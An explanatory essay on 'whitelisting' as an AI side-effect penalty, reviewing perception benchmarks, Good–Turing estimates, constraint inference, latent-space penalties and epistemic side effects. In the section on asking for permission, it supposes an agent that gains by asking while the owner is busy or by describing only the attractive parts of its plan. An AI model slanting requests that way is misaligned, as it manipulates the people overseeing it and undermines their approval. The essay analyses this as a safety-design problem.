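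Other researchers have built harder tests. Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *MOSEv2*, collected 5,024 videos full of crowded and partly hidden objects. About half of the objects vanish at some point and return. According to *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025), another test, VOST, contains objects that people break, tear or reshape, and its validation clips average 21 seconds. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, used VOST to evaluate TubeletGraph, a system they designed to follow objects through such changes.

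The scores below run from 0 to 100. The tracking scores measure how closely a system's outlines match the correct ones, and the scores for named things also reflect whether the system correctly judged that the thing was there. The measures differ from test to test, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Task | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Outline every instance of a named thing in an image | SAM 3: 54.1; people: 72.8; best earlier system: 24.6 | Carion and colleagues |
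| Outline and follow named things in video from smart glasses | SAM 3: 36.4; people: 58.5 | Carion and colleagues |
| Follow prominent objects (DAVIS 2017) | SAM 3: 92.2; SAM 2.1: 90.7 | Carion and colleagues |
| Follow objects in crowded scenes (MOSEv2) | SAM 3: 60.3; SAM 2.1: 47.9 | Carion and colleagues |
| Follow an object after it has vanished and returned (MOSEv2) | 7.8 to 34.9, depending on the system; SAM 3 not included | Ding and colleagues |
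| Follow an object that breaks or changes shape (VOST) | TubeletGraph: about 51 over whole clips, about 37 over the last quarter | Sun and colleagues |

Tracking a whole object that stays in plain view is nearly solved. Naming objects has improved enormously, but SAM 3 is still well behind people. People also score far below 100, partly because many phrases are ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame. A whitelist agent would see a false change whenever its classifier switched between the two readings. None of these scores is an error rate per label, so they can't replace the 1 percent in the kitchen example, but they suggest that 1 percent is optimistic for unusual objects.

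Finding an object again after it has been out of view is much harder. Some systems are good at recognizing that an object has gone but poor at picking it up when it comes back. Cutie, for example, scored 64.5 while objects were absent and 18.3 after they returned. SAM 3 came out after these tests and has a higher overall score on MOSEv2, but we can't tell from that score how much of the gain came from returning objects. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *OAMVOS*, a report on a competition entry built on SAM 3, described a tracker with a special rule for small objects that reappear.

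The worst weakness for a whitelist concerns objects that break. Sun and colleagues found that when an object's appearance changes sharply, trackers tend to mark it as missing. An agent using such a tracker would treat a smashed vase as one that had left the frame, so a penalty that ignores departures would be zero.

TubeletGraph looks for the lost object among regions that newly appear in the video. It keeps those that are close to where the object was and similar enough in kind, so it can accept a butterfly as the continuation of a chrysalis but not a hand holding a sheet of foil as the continuation of the foil box. A language model that takes images as input then describes what happened. On VOST, TubeletGraph raised the share of the object's pixels that the tracker found from 54.5 percent to about 64 percent. The score is still low for the last quarter of each clip, where the broken pieces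 usually are.

Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, point out that even SAM 3 has no way to revise an object's identity when it splits or merges with another. Their system, TIPO, checks every frame for such changes. If a hand passes in front of a coffee pot, the pot's outline falls into two pieces, as it would if the pot came apart. To distinguish the two cases, TIPO selects points on each piece and has a segmentation model outline the object they belong to. The model outlines the whole pot if the hand is merely in the way, but only the selected piece if the pot has come apart. A language model then compares the frame with earlier ones, rejects splits that didn't happen and names the new parts.

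The result is a graph showing which objects turned into which others, with a name for each object and each change. This is nearly the information a whitelist agent needs, and TurnTrout had nothing like it in 2018. To test TIPO, Gardenal and colleagues labelled 256 changes in 50 videos, about half of them assemblies and half disassemblies. They report that TIPO is more accurate than earlier methods and 6 to 15 times faster. TubeletGraph processes about one frame every five seconds, so TIPO may process one to three frames a second.

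That speed might be enough for a slow household robot, but the number of objects is another obstacle. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 runs close to real time on video when it follows about five objects, but the kitchen in the example has 50. TIPO also looks only for objects that separate or join together, so it would miss a carpet getting dirty or a plant dying. The videos in these tests are also short, averaging 45 seconds in Gardenal and colleagues' collection, so they provide little evidence about damage that takes hours or days.

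## Whitelists that are too strict, and generalizing by similarity

Even a robot that classifies every object correctly has a whitelist of only the changes in its recordings. If the recordings leave out a harmless change, the robot receives the same penalty for causing it as for breaking a vase. With n classes, an object can change from any class to any of the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) possible transitions. There are 90 for ten tile colours and 999,000 for a thousand household classes. If each of the four million phrases in SAM 3's training counted as a class, there would be about 16 trillion.

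Most of these never happen. Nothing in a kitchen turns a vase into a cat, so it doesn't matter whether that transition is on the list. How much the omissions matter depends on how often the robot will need a harmless change that the recordings left out.

### How much the recordings miss

A designer can estimate this from the recordings themselves with the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953:

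share of future changes not on the list ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of changes in the recordings, and N₁ is the number of transitions that appear exactly once. If the recordings contain 500 harmless changes and 40 transitions appear only once, about 8 percent (40/500) of future harmless changes will be missing from the whitelist.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 500 changes at random and treating it as the next one the robot will meet. Its transition is missing from the other 499 only if it appeared once in the 500, which is true of 40 changes.

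With 8 percent of harmless changes missing from the whitelist, a robot that makes 50 harmless changes a day will incur about four undeserved penalties. Longer jobs are more likely to include at least one. If each change's chance of being missing is independent of the others, a job of ten harmless changes has about a 43 percent chance (0.92¹⁰) of avoiding any penalty.

Further recording closes the gaps slowly. At 8 percent, the next 100 recorded changes would add at most about eight entries, most of them for things that seldom happen. (Taking the transitive closure adds others, but only where recorded changes link up.)

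The 8 percent is also probably too low, because the estimate assumes that the recorded changes are independent and that the robot will meet the same mix of changes at work. A clip of somebody washing thirty plates adds thirty to N and nothing to N₁, so the list looks more complete than it is. And a robot trained on recordings from one kitchen may work in another, where people cook differently.

### When a gap does harm

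In a comment, TurnTrout described the whitelist as defining a conservative region of outcomes that excludes some good ones and, he hoped, many more bad ones.

His claim that a gap is only a missed opportunity holds when the robot can safely do nothing. A robot whose recordings showed only flat sheets may leave a fitted one in the basket for somebody else to fold.

A whitelist that is too strict fails when leaving things alone does harm. Suppose the penalty covers only the robot's own changes, and a pan catches fire. The robot could smother the fire with foam, but nobody recorded a kitchen fire, so the change from burning pan to foam-covered pan isn't on the list. If putting out the fire earns 4 points and λ is 5, the robot lets the pan burn. Recordings of ordinary days are likely to have this kind of gap because emergencies are rare.

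A gap can also penalize the robot for reversing a change it was allowed to make. If a clip ends before anybody turns the tap off, the list allows closed tap → running tap but not the reverse. The robot can then start the water without penalty but loses λ points for stopping it. If the robot has no class for a wet floor, it also gets no penalty for causing a flood.

A strict list can do harm in a third way, by tempting the designer to lower λ. Suppose a tidying job earns 12 points and needs five harmless changes that aren't on the list. The robot will do the job only if 5λ is less than 12, which means λ must be below 2.4. But the robot that could save 2 points by going through a vase, and was unsure enough that only 0.7 of its belief moved, went around only when λ was above about 2.9. No value of λ gets the room tidied and also protects the vase. If customers complain that the robot refuses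 to work, the designer will be tempted to lower λ until it does, and the robot will then break the vase, even though the only changes wrongly left off the list were harmless.

This is probably the most serious objection to the claim, because it applies whenever the list has many gaps and all penalties share a single weight, even without an emergency or a badly cut clip.

### Asking for permission

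TurnTrout's remedy is to let the agent ask a person to extend the list when one missing transition blocks several plans that would otherwise earn high reward.

The agent can use a simple method to choose which transition to ask about: compare its current best plan with the best plan it would have if the transition were on the list. If permission to polish tarnished spoons would gain 9 points and permission to wash a dusty lamp would gain 1, the agent should ask about the spoons. Checking transitions one at a time can miss cases where two are needed together. If a route has two closed doors, for example, permission to open only one of them gains nothing. The method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh avoids this by comparing whole sets of features.

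If the robot makes 50 changes a day and 8 percent of them prompt a question, it would ask roughly four questions on its first day and fewer as the list grew, which most households could tolerate. However, the agent now has a reason to seek a yes. Suppose it can earn 10 points with permission and 4 without it. An agent that learns from experience may start asking while the owner is busy, or describing only the attractive parts of its plan, to gain the extra 6 points.

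TurnTrout wanted the agent to be indifferent to whether the person approves, but his post doesn't explain how to arrange this. If the agent gets 10 points when a plan is approved and 4 when it is refused or the agent never asks, giving it 6 extra points for a refusal would leave it with 10 whatever the person answered. But it would then gain by asking permission for grand plans that it expected the person to turn down. Taking away 6 points for an approval would instead leave it with 4 either way, so it would have no reason to slant the question, but also no reason to ask. This second arrangement could work if a separate, fixed program asked the questions whenever a blocked plan would gain more than some threshold.

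People may also answer a fair question wrongly, and TurnTrout expected even careful people to approve some changes by mistake. He wanted the agent to be corrigible, meaning open to correction, and to check with people first when an outcome might not be what they wanted. This is a demanding requirement, because an agent that can tell when an approved change is unwelcome already knows much of what its users value, and whitelisting was meant for agents that don't.

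### A tolerable future

TurnTrout's main reason for extending the list after training was that whitelisting "could get us stuck in a tolerable yet sub-optimal future". A list learned from recordings contains only what people were doing at the time. Recordings from 1880 would show people trimming oil lamps and shoeing horses, but hardly anyone wiring a house for electricity.

An overly strict whitelist hardly matters for one household robot, since the owner can hire an electrician to do what the robot won't. It would matter more if agents did most of the work in an economy, because people would have few other ways to get new things done. It would matter most if a powerful agent also stopped other people from making changes that weren't on its whitelist.

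Letting the agent ask for extensions to the whitelist helps with this, but the agent described in the post would propose only changes it needed for its own plans. It would never propose a change that greatly benefited people but didn't help its plans, so somebody would have to think of that change and add it to the list unprompted.

### Avoided, or never useful

A whitelist gives the same penalty to harmful changes that people avoid and harmless changes that they rarely want, because both are missing from the recordings. People don't put a hot pan down on a polished table, although it is often the nearest surface, because it would leave a mark. They also don't paint their spoons blue, but only because hardly anyone wants blue spoons.

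Researchers in constraint inference try to distinguish forbidden changes from unhelpful ones by considering what the people in the recordings were trying to do. If a change would have helped them and they avoided it, there was probably a rule against it. If it wouldn't have helped, its absence isn't evidence of a rule.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They start with a model of the surroundings, the reward for the task and a set of demonstrations. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose well, and that the probability of a course of action is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. A rule removes every course of action that breaks it, which makes the remaining ones more probable. They look for the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable.

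Suppose a person can cross a house by three routes. Walking over a pale rug has a reward of −2, going around by the hall −4, and going out through the garden −8. Ten recordings all show people using the hall.

| Rule | Chance that one person uses the hall | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11.9% | about 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Keep out of the garden | 11.9% | about 1 in 1.7 billion |
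| Keep off the rug | 98.2% | 83% |
| Keep off the rug and out of the garden | 100% | 100% |

Ten people would be very unlikely to all pass up the quickest route if there were no rule about the rug. A rule about the garden explains almost nothing, because people would rarely have gone that way anyway.

In the last row, forbidding the garden as well makes the recordings certain, because ruling out anything that people didn't do can only make what they did more probable. A method that only maximized the probability of the recordings would therefore forbid every course of action not in them, which is as strict as a whitelist can be.

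*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's algorithm as a greedy procedure that starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the probability most. The procedure needs a stopping condition, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version that weighs the gain in probability against the size of the constraint set. In the example, the rug rule raises the natural logarithm of the probability by about 21, and the garden rule then adds less than 0.2. If each rule carries a penalty of 1, the method keeps the rug rule and rejects the garden rule.

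Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on recordings of people walking. They learned a reward from walks through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle there.

The method depends on strong assumptions. It needs a reward that is either supplied or learned from earlier behaviour, and nobody has a formula for what a person wants while making dinner. It also needs every demonstration to obey the rule. If one person in ten steps on the rug, the method can't learn the rug rule, though it may learn a weaker one.

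The method also doesn't distinguish what is forbidden from what is impossible. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h, but a particular car stays below 100 because of a speed limit and accelerates gently because its engine is weak. It counts both as constraints. This could mislead a robot that is stronger than the people it learns from. If nobody in the recordings moves the refrigerator to sweep behind it, the robot may treat moving it as forbidden, when people just find it too heavy.

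### Newer ways to infer a rule

More recent methods can handle continuous movement, where there are too many courses of action to list. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between two steps. The first trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The second trains a classifier to distinguish the states this agent visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. If the agent keeps walking across the rug and the expert never does, the classifier learns to mark the rug as forbidden.

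Some methods of this kind have to try forbidden actions while they learn, or need recordings of other people doing so. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, aim to avoid both. They train a model to predict how a system moves, using only safe demonstrations. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly alter the expert's actions and use the model to predict the outcome. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, they treat it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

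An expert who has found the best permitted course of action can do better only by breaking a rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove this for a perfect expert and a perfect model. The proof shows that an altered version breaks a rule at some step, but not which step, so they train a neural network to give the whole stretch a high average score.

They tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. Each method marked 15 percent of the map as forbidden. They scored each map by dividing the area that was both marked and truly forbidden by the area that was either, so a perfect map would score 1. Their method averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, their main comparison, averaged 0.425, although it also had recordings that could include violations.

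A program that planned routes with the new maps spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Some of these violations resulted from the steering, which clipped corners and broke the rules up to 6 percent of the time even with the true map. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent relative to ICSDICE.

Safe recordings can reveal a good deal about what is forbidden, at least when the reward is known and the expert is nearly optimal. Zhang, Chou and Chiu don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice. People in a kitchen are much further from optimal than the experts in these simulations. Someone who habitually takes the long way around would lead the method to forbid the short way, making the list too strict again.

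*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that the reward is known and that every demonstration comes from the same type of expert. Its method, MOCI, sorts demonstrations into groups, learns what each group prefers and infers the constraints that all the groups share. A designer who collected recordings from many households would need a method like this, since some cooks may be in more of a hurry than others.

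All these methods list what is forbidden and allow everything else. Using one in place of a whitelist would therefore give up whitelisting's main advantage. If nobody recorded ever had anything to gain by breaking a vase, the recordings contain no evidence of a rule against it, and a robot that later finds a vase in its way may break it.

Constraint inference would be more useful for deciding which questions to ask. If the people in the recordings gave up something to avoid a change, the agent could leave that change off the whitelist without asking. It could save its questions for changes that would help it now but would never have helped those people, because the recordings contain no evidence about whether those changes are acceptable.

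### Distance instead of classes

TurnTrout proposed to fill the gaps by similarity. If the robot has seen somebody wash a dirty plate, it should need little or no further permission to wash a dirty bowl. In a latent space, which a neural network learns from data, each object is a point and similar objects should lie close together. Each recorded change then has a start point and an end point. For a change from z₁ to z₂, TurnTrout suggested this measure:

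penalty = the smallest value of d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) over all recorded changes

Here d is straight-line distance. The agent finds the recorded change whose start and end are closest to those of the new change, and the penalty is the sum of the two distances.

Suppose the only recording shows a dirty plate at (0, 0) becoming a clean plate at (3, 4). Repeating exactly that change has a penalty of 0. A change from (0, 1) to (3, 4) starts 1 unit from the recorded start and ends at the recorded end, so its penalty is 1.

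But the formula also penalizes leaving a dirty plate alone. An untouched plate starts and ends at (0, 0). Its start matches the recording, but its end is 5 away from (3, 4), so the penalty is 5. Washing the plate has a penalty of 0, so the formula pushes the agent to wash it, though the whitelist was only meant to allow washing. A vase that stays at (10, 0) is 10 away from the recorded start and about 8 from the recorded end, so it adds a penalty of about 18 at every step.

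This is clearly not what TurnTrout meant, since he wrote that any movement in the latent space is undesirable unless a recording permits it. His own picture suggests a repair. He compared recorded changes to one-way wormholes, which are shortcuts from one place in the space to another. A traveller doesn't have to use a shortcut, and somebody who is already at the destination needn't travel at all. So the penalty should be the length of the direct route or of the route through the best shortcut, whichever is smaller:

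penalty = min { d(z₁, z₂), smallest value of d(z₁, z_start) + d(z_end, z₂) }

| Change | As written | With the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty plate is washed: (0, 0) → (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| Similar change: (0, 1) → (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty plate stays dirty: (0, 0) → (0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Vase stays whole: (10, 0) → (10, 0) | about 18 | 0 |
| Clean plate gets dirty: (3, 4) → (0, 0) | 10 | 5 |

An object that doesn't change now has no penalty, and the shortcut still works in only one direction. Making a clean plate dirty has the full penalty of 5, because the direct route is shorter than going to the shortcut's entrance and back from its exit. A route could also use several shortcuts in a row, which would be equivalent to a transitive closure.

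With the direct route included, perception errors matter again. If they shift each object's point by 0.1 at every step, 50 objects over 200 steps add about 1,000 to the penalty, while dirtying a clean plate adds only 5. The agent would have to treat small movements as noise, and then slow damage could again go unpenalized.

### What counts as similar

If a dirty bowl is at (0, 1) and a clean bowl is at (3, 5), the bowl is 1 unit from the plate both before and after washing, so the penalty for washing it is 2. Without the plate recording, the penalty would be 5. One recording therefore lowers the penalty for many related changes without removing it, and the designer doesn't have to list each change. TurnTrout thought this could provide the graded permissions a commenter had asked for, with some objects freer to change than others.

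However, the formula matches the start and the end separately. The change from (0, 1) to (3, 4), which would turn a dirty bowl into a clean plate, had a penalty of 1, half the penalty for washing the bowl. A designer could instead compare the direction and length of the whole movement, so that washing a bowl would match washing a plate exactly. But the same rule would permit that movement anywhere in the space, including for objects that nobody would want changed that way.

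The method depends on whether distance in the space corresponds to differences that people care about. A fine crack may ruin an expensive vase but hardly change how it looks. If the space mostly reflects appearance, the direct route from the whole vase to the cracked one will be very short. The agent could then crack the vase for almost no penalty, even if no such change had been recorded.

TurnTrout wasn't sure that distances would match people's sense of what is similar, though he thought it was achievable. The same commenter pointed out that people disagree about what is similar and may never settle some cases, such as whether graffiti is art or vandalism.

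The designer might at least be able to inspect the space before letting the agent act. TurnTrout listed "generative previews" among the advantages of this version. He presumably meant that a network could turn points in the space back into pictures, so the designer could see which changes would be penalized only lightly.

### Tiles and traffic lights

One commenter had worried that whitelisting would need too many entries to be practical, as older AI systems built on hand-written rules did. The commenter became more hopeful because of learned spaces and lists, but still doubted that an agent could generalize correctly.

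A robot that may paint floor tiles any of ten colours needs 90 transitions on its whitelist, including red tile → blue tile and blue tile → red tile, and the recordings won't show them all. The agent could fill in the rest by assuming that if one colour may change into another, the reverse is fine too. But if an agent that controls traffic lights has seen red light → green light, the same assumption would also permit green light → red light.

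(A real traffic light does have to turn red again, usually after a yellow. The danger is presumably a light that turns red at the wrong moment or without warning.)

Each of the two lists contains a change from one colour to another, and the agent has to decide whether the reverse is also allowed. People know that the reverse is harmless for tiles, whose colour is decoration, but not for traffic lights, because drivers rely on the colour to decide whether to stop. To tell the cases apart, an agent would have to know what the colours are for, and neither the class names nor the recorded changes contain that information.

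The latent-space formula has the same problem. With the direct route included, a recording of a red light turning green does not lower the penalty for the reverse change, which is suitably cautious. But the same strictness means that a recording of somebody painting a red tile blue doesn't lower the penalty for painting a blue tile red. And if the network represents red and green lights almost identically, the direct route between them is short, so the penalty for turning the light red may be small anyway.

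TurnTrout largely conceded the point. He replied that one might have to accept that the robot will incur penalties for painting tiles in ways it hasn't seen. He suggested that in a latent space, one permitted paint job might reduce the penalty for others without removing it. He didn't see how to expect reasonable generalization beyond that, because of the traffic lights, and he said it wasn't clear how big a problem this was.

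For the tiles, asking the owner would work better than generalizing by similarity. The owner could allow all 90 transitions with one answer by approving "any tile, any colour". But the agent would have to propose that general rule, and in TurnTrout's version it asks about one transition at a time.

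## Whitelists that are too permissive

Gaps make a whitelist too strict, but a whitelist can also permit changes that nobody wants. TurnTrout assumed that the training videos would show only acceptable changes, so the agent is allowed to make any change it sees in them. But videos of a kitchen can include accidents. If somebody drops a glass, the agent adds whole glass → broken glass to its list. It can then break any glass in any house without penalty.

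### Seen once, allowed for good

Suppose a particular harmful change has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in each recorded event, and the events are independent. The chance that it appears at least once in N events is:

1 − 0.999ᴺ

The probability is 39 percent for 500 events and about 99 percent for 5,000. If twenty different accidents are each this likely, a list built from 5,000 events will probably contain nearly all of them. Recording more events fills the gaps in a strict list but also adds more accidents to it.

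The demonstrations used to teach robots can contain mistakes. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) describes a project to let disabled people show a robot how they prefer to do everyday tasks. The demonstrators bumped the arm into shelves, dropped objects over the side and sometimes failed to finish. The researchers kept all of this in the training data, and the robot learned to correct its own mistakes. Researchers sometimes assume that demonstrations contain no such mistakes. For example, *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (2018) assumes that the supervisor never violates a constraint.

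Watching somebody make a mistake and recover can help a robot learn how to act, but a whitelist agent shown the same recording would treat the mistake as allowed.

One precaution is to list a change only after the agent has seen it several times. The table gives the chance that a change gets onto a list built from 5,000 events, depending on how common the change is and how many sightings the designer requires.

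| Sightings required | Appears in 0.02% of events | Appears in 0.1% | Appears in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 3% | over 99.9% |

Requiring ten sightings keeps most rare accidents off the list, but it also removes harmless changes that are just as rare, such as replacing a fuse. It would almost certainly remove putting out a pan fire too. Frequent harms stay on the list, so if the cooks in the recordings regularly burn the bottoms of their pans, the robot may do the same.

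A better measure would divide the number of times people made each change by the number of chances they had to make it. Suppose people in the recordings handle glasses 1,000 times and break five, and replace all five of the light bulbs that fail. Both changes appear five times, but people broke a glass 0.5 percent of the times they handled one and replaced a bulb every time one failed. This measure would separate the broken glass from the new bulb, but it would still exclude things people do deliberately but rarely, like opening an umbrella that hangs in the hall all year.

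Computer security researchers faced similar choices in the 1990s when they built programs to detect break-ins. These detectors learn which sequences of system calls (requests to the core of the operating system) are normal for a piece of software. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared several ways of representing normal behaviour, including a simple list of every sequence observed and a method based on relative frequencies. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected examples by deliberately running each program in as many normal ways as they could and by tracing programs in live use.

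A designer could likewise stage the recordings for a household robot. The designer would then have chosen each change on purpose, which is closer to approval than a live recording is. But staged recordings leave out whatever the designer didn't think to stage, so the whitelist becomes stricter again.

No method of counting can show whether people approved of what they did, so somebody has to judge the entries. The reviewer can do this by reading the list, without watching the recordings. Five thousand events might produce only a few hundred different transitions, and striking out whole glass → broken glass takes a second.

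Examples of what is forbidden can also quickly reduce the number of possible constraints. In one experiment in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), there were initially 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden places. Four safe demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding unsafe examples that the method generated left only three.

### When every entry is acceptable

Some entries are harder to judge because the change is only sometimes acceptable. If the agent sees a gardener pull up weeds, it adds "living plant → dead plant" to its whitelist, and a reviewer might reasonably approve the entry. But if the classifier has a single class for all plants, the entry also allows the agent to kill the orchid on the windowsill.

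The designer can split the class into weeds and other plants, but every split makes the list harder to fill. Dividing each of 100 classes in two raises the number of possible transitions from 9,900 to 39,800, while the number of recorded changes stays the same. Finer classes therefore make the list less permissive but can leave it too strict.

Coarse classes also hide damage that leaves an object in the same class. A chipped vase is still a vase unless the classifier has a class for chipped ones. TurnTrout hoped that a harm the classes missed would usually lead to one they captured, and gave pollution as an example. A robot that pours solvent into a stream may have no class for dirty water, but it would be penalized when living fish became dead fish. This works only if the agent predicts the dead fish, or sees them soon enough to connect them with the solvent.

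Even with fine-grained classes, a change may be welcome in one situation and not in another. Suppose the recordings show a resident unlocking the front door for a friend. The robot adds "locked door → unlocked door" to its whitelist, and may then unlock the door for a burglar at night. A designer could attach conditions to the entry, such as who is outside and whether anybody is awake. But ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible situations, and the recordings will show someone unlocking the door in only a few of them.

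The list also sets no limit on quantity. A person who burns a log in the fireplace adds log → ash to the list, and the penalty for a listed change is zero however many times it happens. A robot rewarded for keeping the house warm could burn the season's whole supply of firewood in a night, or all the timber from a forest, without penalty.

TurnTrout mentions a quota in a different context, where the agent would be penalized for a transition only after it had happened more often than it would have without the agent. A designer could also use the recordings to set quotas for listed changes. If nobody burned more than three logs in an evening and λ is 5, a robot that burns 40 would lose 185 points for the other 37. But a robot heating a hotel would need a larger quota, and a thousand household robots could still burn 3,000 logs an evening together.

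### Steps that lead somewhere else

Harmless entries can also combine to allow a harmful change. Suppose an orchard owner approves tree → log, with a few dead trees in mind, and log → ash for the fireplace. The robot can now turn the whole orchard into ash, even though nobody approved tree → ash.

TurnTrout's principle about preferences fails here because the owner accepts each step in some circumstances, but not every combination of steps. Leaving tree → ash off the list doesn't help much, because a robot could avoid the penalty by sawing up the tree before burning it.

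The transitive closure of a whitelist can be much larger than the whitelist itself. A chain of ten classes has nine transitions from one class to the next, but its closure has 45. A person who approves the nine has therefore approved 36 others, perhaps without thinking about any of them. If the last class can also turn back into the first, all 90 possible transitions are allowed.

A computer could show the reviewer those 36 extra changes. But if one of them is unacceptable, deleting it has no effect as long as the robot can still bring it about through a series of allowed changes. To prevent it, either the reviewer has to remove one of those steps, which may be useful in itself, or the agent has to remember what each object used to be. An agent with such a memory could treat a log from the orchard differently from a log delivered by a shop. But since all firewood was once a tree, the agent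 would also need to know which trees the owner was willing to burn.

### Damage without a change of class

A whitelist agent would incur no penalty for wiping a hard drive with a strong magnet, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards and looks the same. TurnTrout wrote that whitelisting was wholly unable to capture the importance of information, and that he didn't know how to represent it sensibly even in a latent space.

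Adding the classes "full drive" and "blank drive" would cover the magnet if the agent could read the drive. It wouldn't cover a robot that overwrote the only copy of a novel and left everything else in place. The same problem arises with paper files. If a robot shuffles the contents of a filing cabinet, every sheet survives intact, but the owner may be unable to find anything.

Moving an object can do harm even if the object doesn't change. The commenter who wanted the agent to keep books within reach raised this problem, and TurnTrout replied that "out of reach" depends on who is reaching. He wasn't sure the whitelist should penalize moving things at all. He thought most worries about it would go away as long as the moves didn't lead to changes that were off the list, as putting people in space without protection soon would.

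The commenter answered that the harm need not be so obvious, since people themselves sometimes drop things where nobody can get them back. TurnTrout said he hadn't thought of this. He suggested that the agent's ordinary reward might prevent such losses, because an agent that needs an object later has a reason not to lose it. He also said that if an agent's values had nothing to do with ours, we might have worse problems than misplaced objects.

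The first answer covers only the things that the agent will need. A robot that puts a diabetic's insulin on a high shelf loses nothing. The person may become ill, but the change healthy person → ill person would be penalized only if the agent predicts the illness or is there to see it. Adding a class for objects out of reach would also cause trouble, because parents put medicine on a high shelf so that a child can't get it.

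### What people are left believing

A robot can also do harm by changing what people believe. In 2018, a commenter on TurnTrout's post noted that when a robot builds a house, one effect is that somebody sees the robot building it. The commenter didn't know how to represent such an effect formally.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2022), in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, named these effects "epistemic side effects", meaning side effects on what people or other agents know or believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a robot can destroy knowledge without changing anybody's mind. If it eats the cake in your fridge while you are out, you still believe there is cake, but you are now wrong.

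An agent can also leave people ignorant, for example by changing a password or moving things to places they don't know about. Even a true belief can do harm. Suppose Bob thinks the shopping mall is closed and doesn't know there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant correctly tells him the mall is open, he may go there and get infected. McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argued that harms like these may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't see what somebody knows or believes.

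Klassen and colleagues tested a way to avoid some of these effects. In their set-up a robot does its job first and a person acts afterwards. The robot sees everything, while the person sees only part of the scene. The robot gets its ordinary reward at each step, and at the last step it also gets a bonus:

bonus = γ × α₂ × expected V(h, s)

V is the total reward the person can expect from then on. It depends on both h, what the person has observed, and s, the actual state of the world, because the person chooses actions based on h but the results of those actions depend on s. The expectation is over the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. The designer chooses the weight α₂, and γ discounts later rewards. In the experiments γ was 1, so it had no effect. The robot gave the person's reward about four times the weight of its own.

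The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen, where the robot and the person each lost 1 point for each of their own actions. To cook a meal, the robot needed utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right. The person would later want either the utensils or the dishes, and expected to find both in their usual places.

A robot with only its ordinary reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. Another robot considered the person's reward but assumed the person could see everything, so it put all the items in the right-hand cupboard, which was easier for the person to reach. The robot that allowed for what the person couldn't see gave up 4 extra points to put each item back where it came from.

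| What the person faced | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumed the person sees everything | Robot that allowed for limited sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted dishes, would check both cupboards | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wanted utensils, would check both cupboards | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wanted dishes, would check only one cupboard | never found them | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign in the robot's way | −10 | −10 | 0 |
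| Expired food in a cupboard the robot had opened | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The numbers are the extra reward or penalty the person received because of the robot's behaviour. In the wet-floor test, the first two robots knocked over the sign, so the person slipped. The third went around it, which lost 2 points. In the last test, the first two robots left the cupboard open, and the person saw the food, ate it and became ill. The third robot closed the door.

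Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand for these small demonstrations. A robot in a real house would have to learn it, which they leave for future work. Their method also doesn't penalise false beliefs themselves, so the robot has no reason to avoid causing one that doesn't reduce the person's later reward.

A whitelist might have prevented the fall, if the classifier distinguished a standing sign from a fallen one. It would not have prevented the problem with the cupboards, because dishes on the wrong shelf are still dishes and people open cupboard doors all the time. Extending the whitelist to beliefs and penalizing any change in them would not be enough either, because if a robot moves the dishes for a good reason, the person's belief about where they are ought to change too.

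### When a floor becomes tiles

The penalties also depend on the agent continuing to divide the world in the same way. TurnTrout gives the example of an agent whose whitelist doesn't include floor → tiles, so it is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. The agent may later come to see the floor as many separate tiles. If it then pulls one up, the tile is still classed as a tile, so there is no penalty.

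Researchers call this an ontological crisis. The agent's ontology (its way of dividing up the world) has changed, and it is no longer clear how its old goals or rules apply. TurnTrout was optimistic at first. He thought the same world should get the same score before and after a change of ontology. He then found that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written about the problem at length on Arbital. TurnTrout concluded that it would be hard to prove a whitelist keeps its meaning, even if one knew exactly how the old classes corresponded to the new ones.

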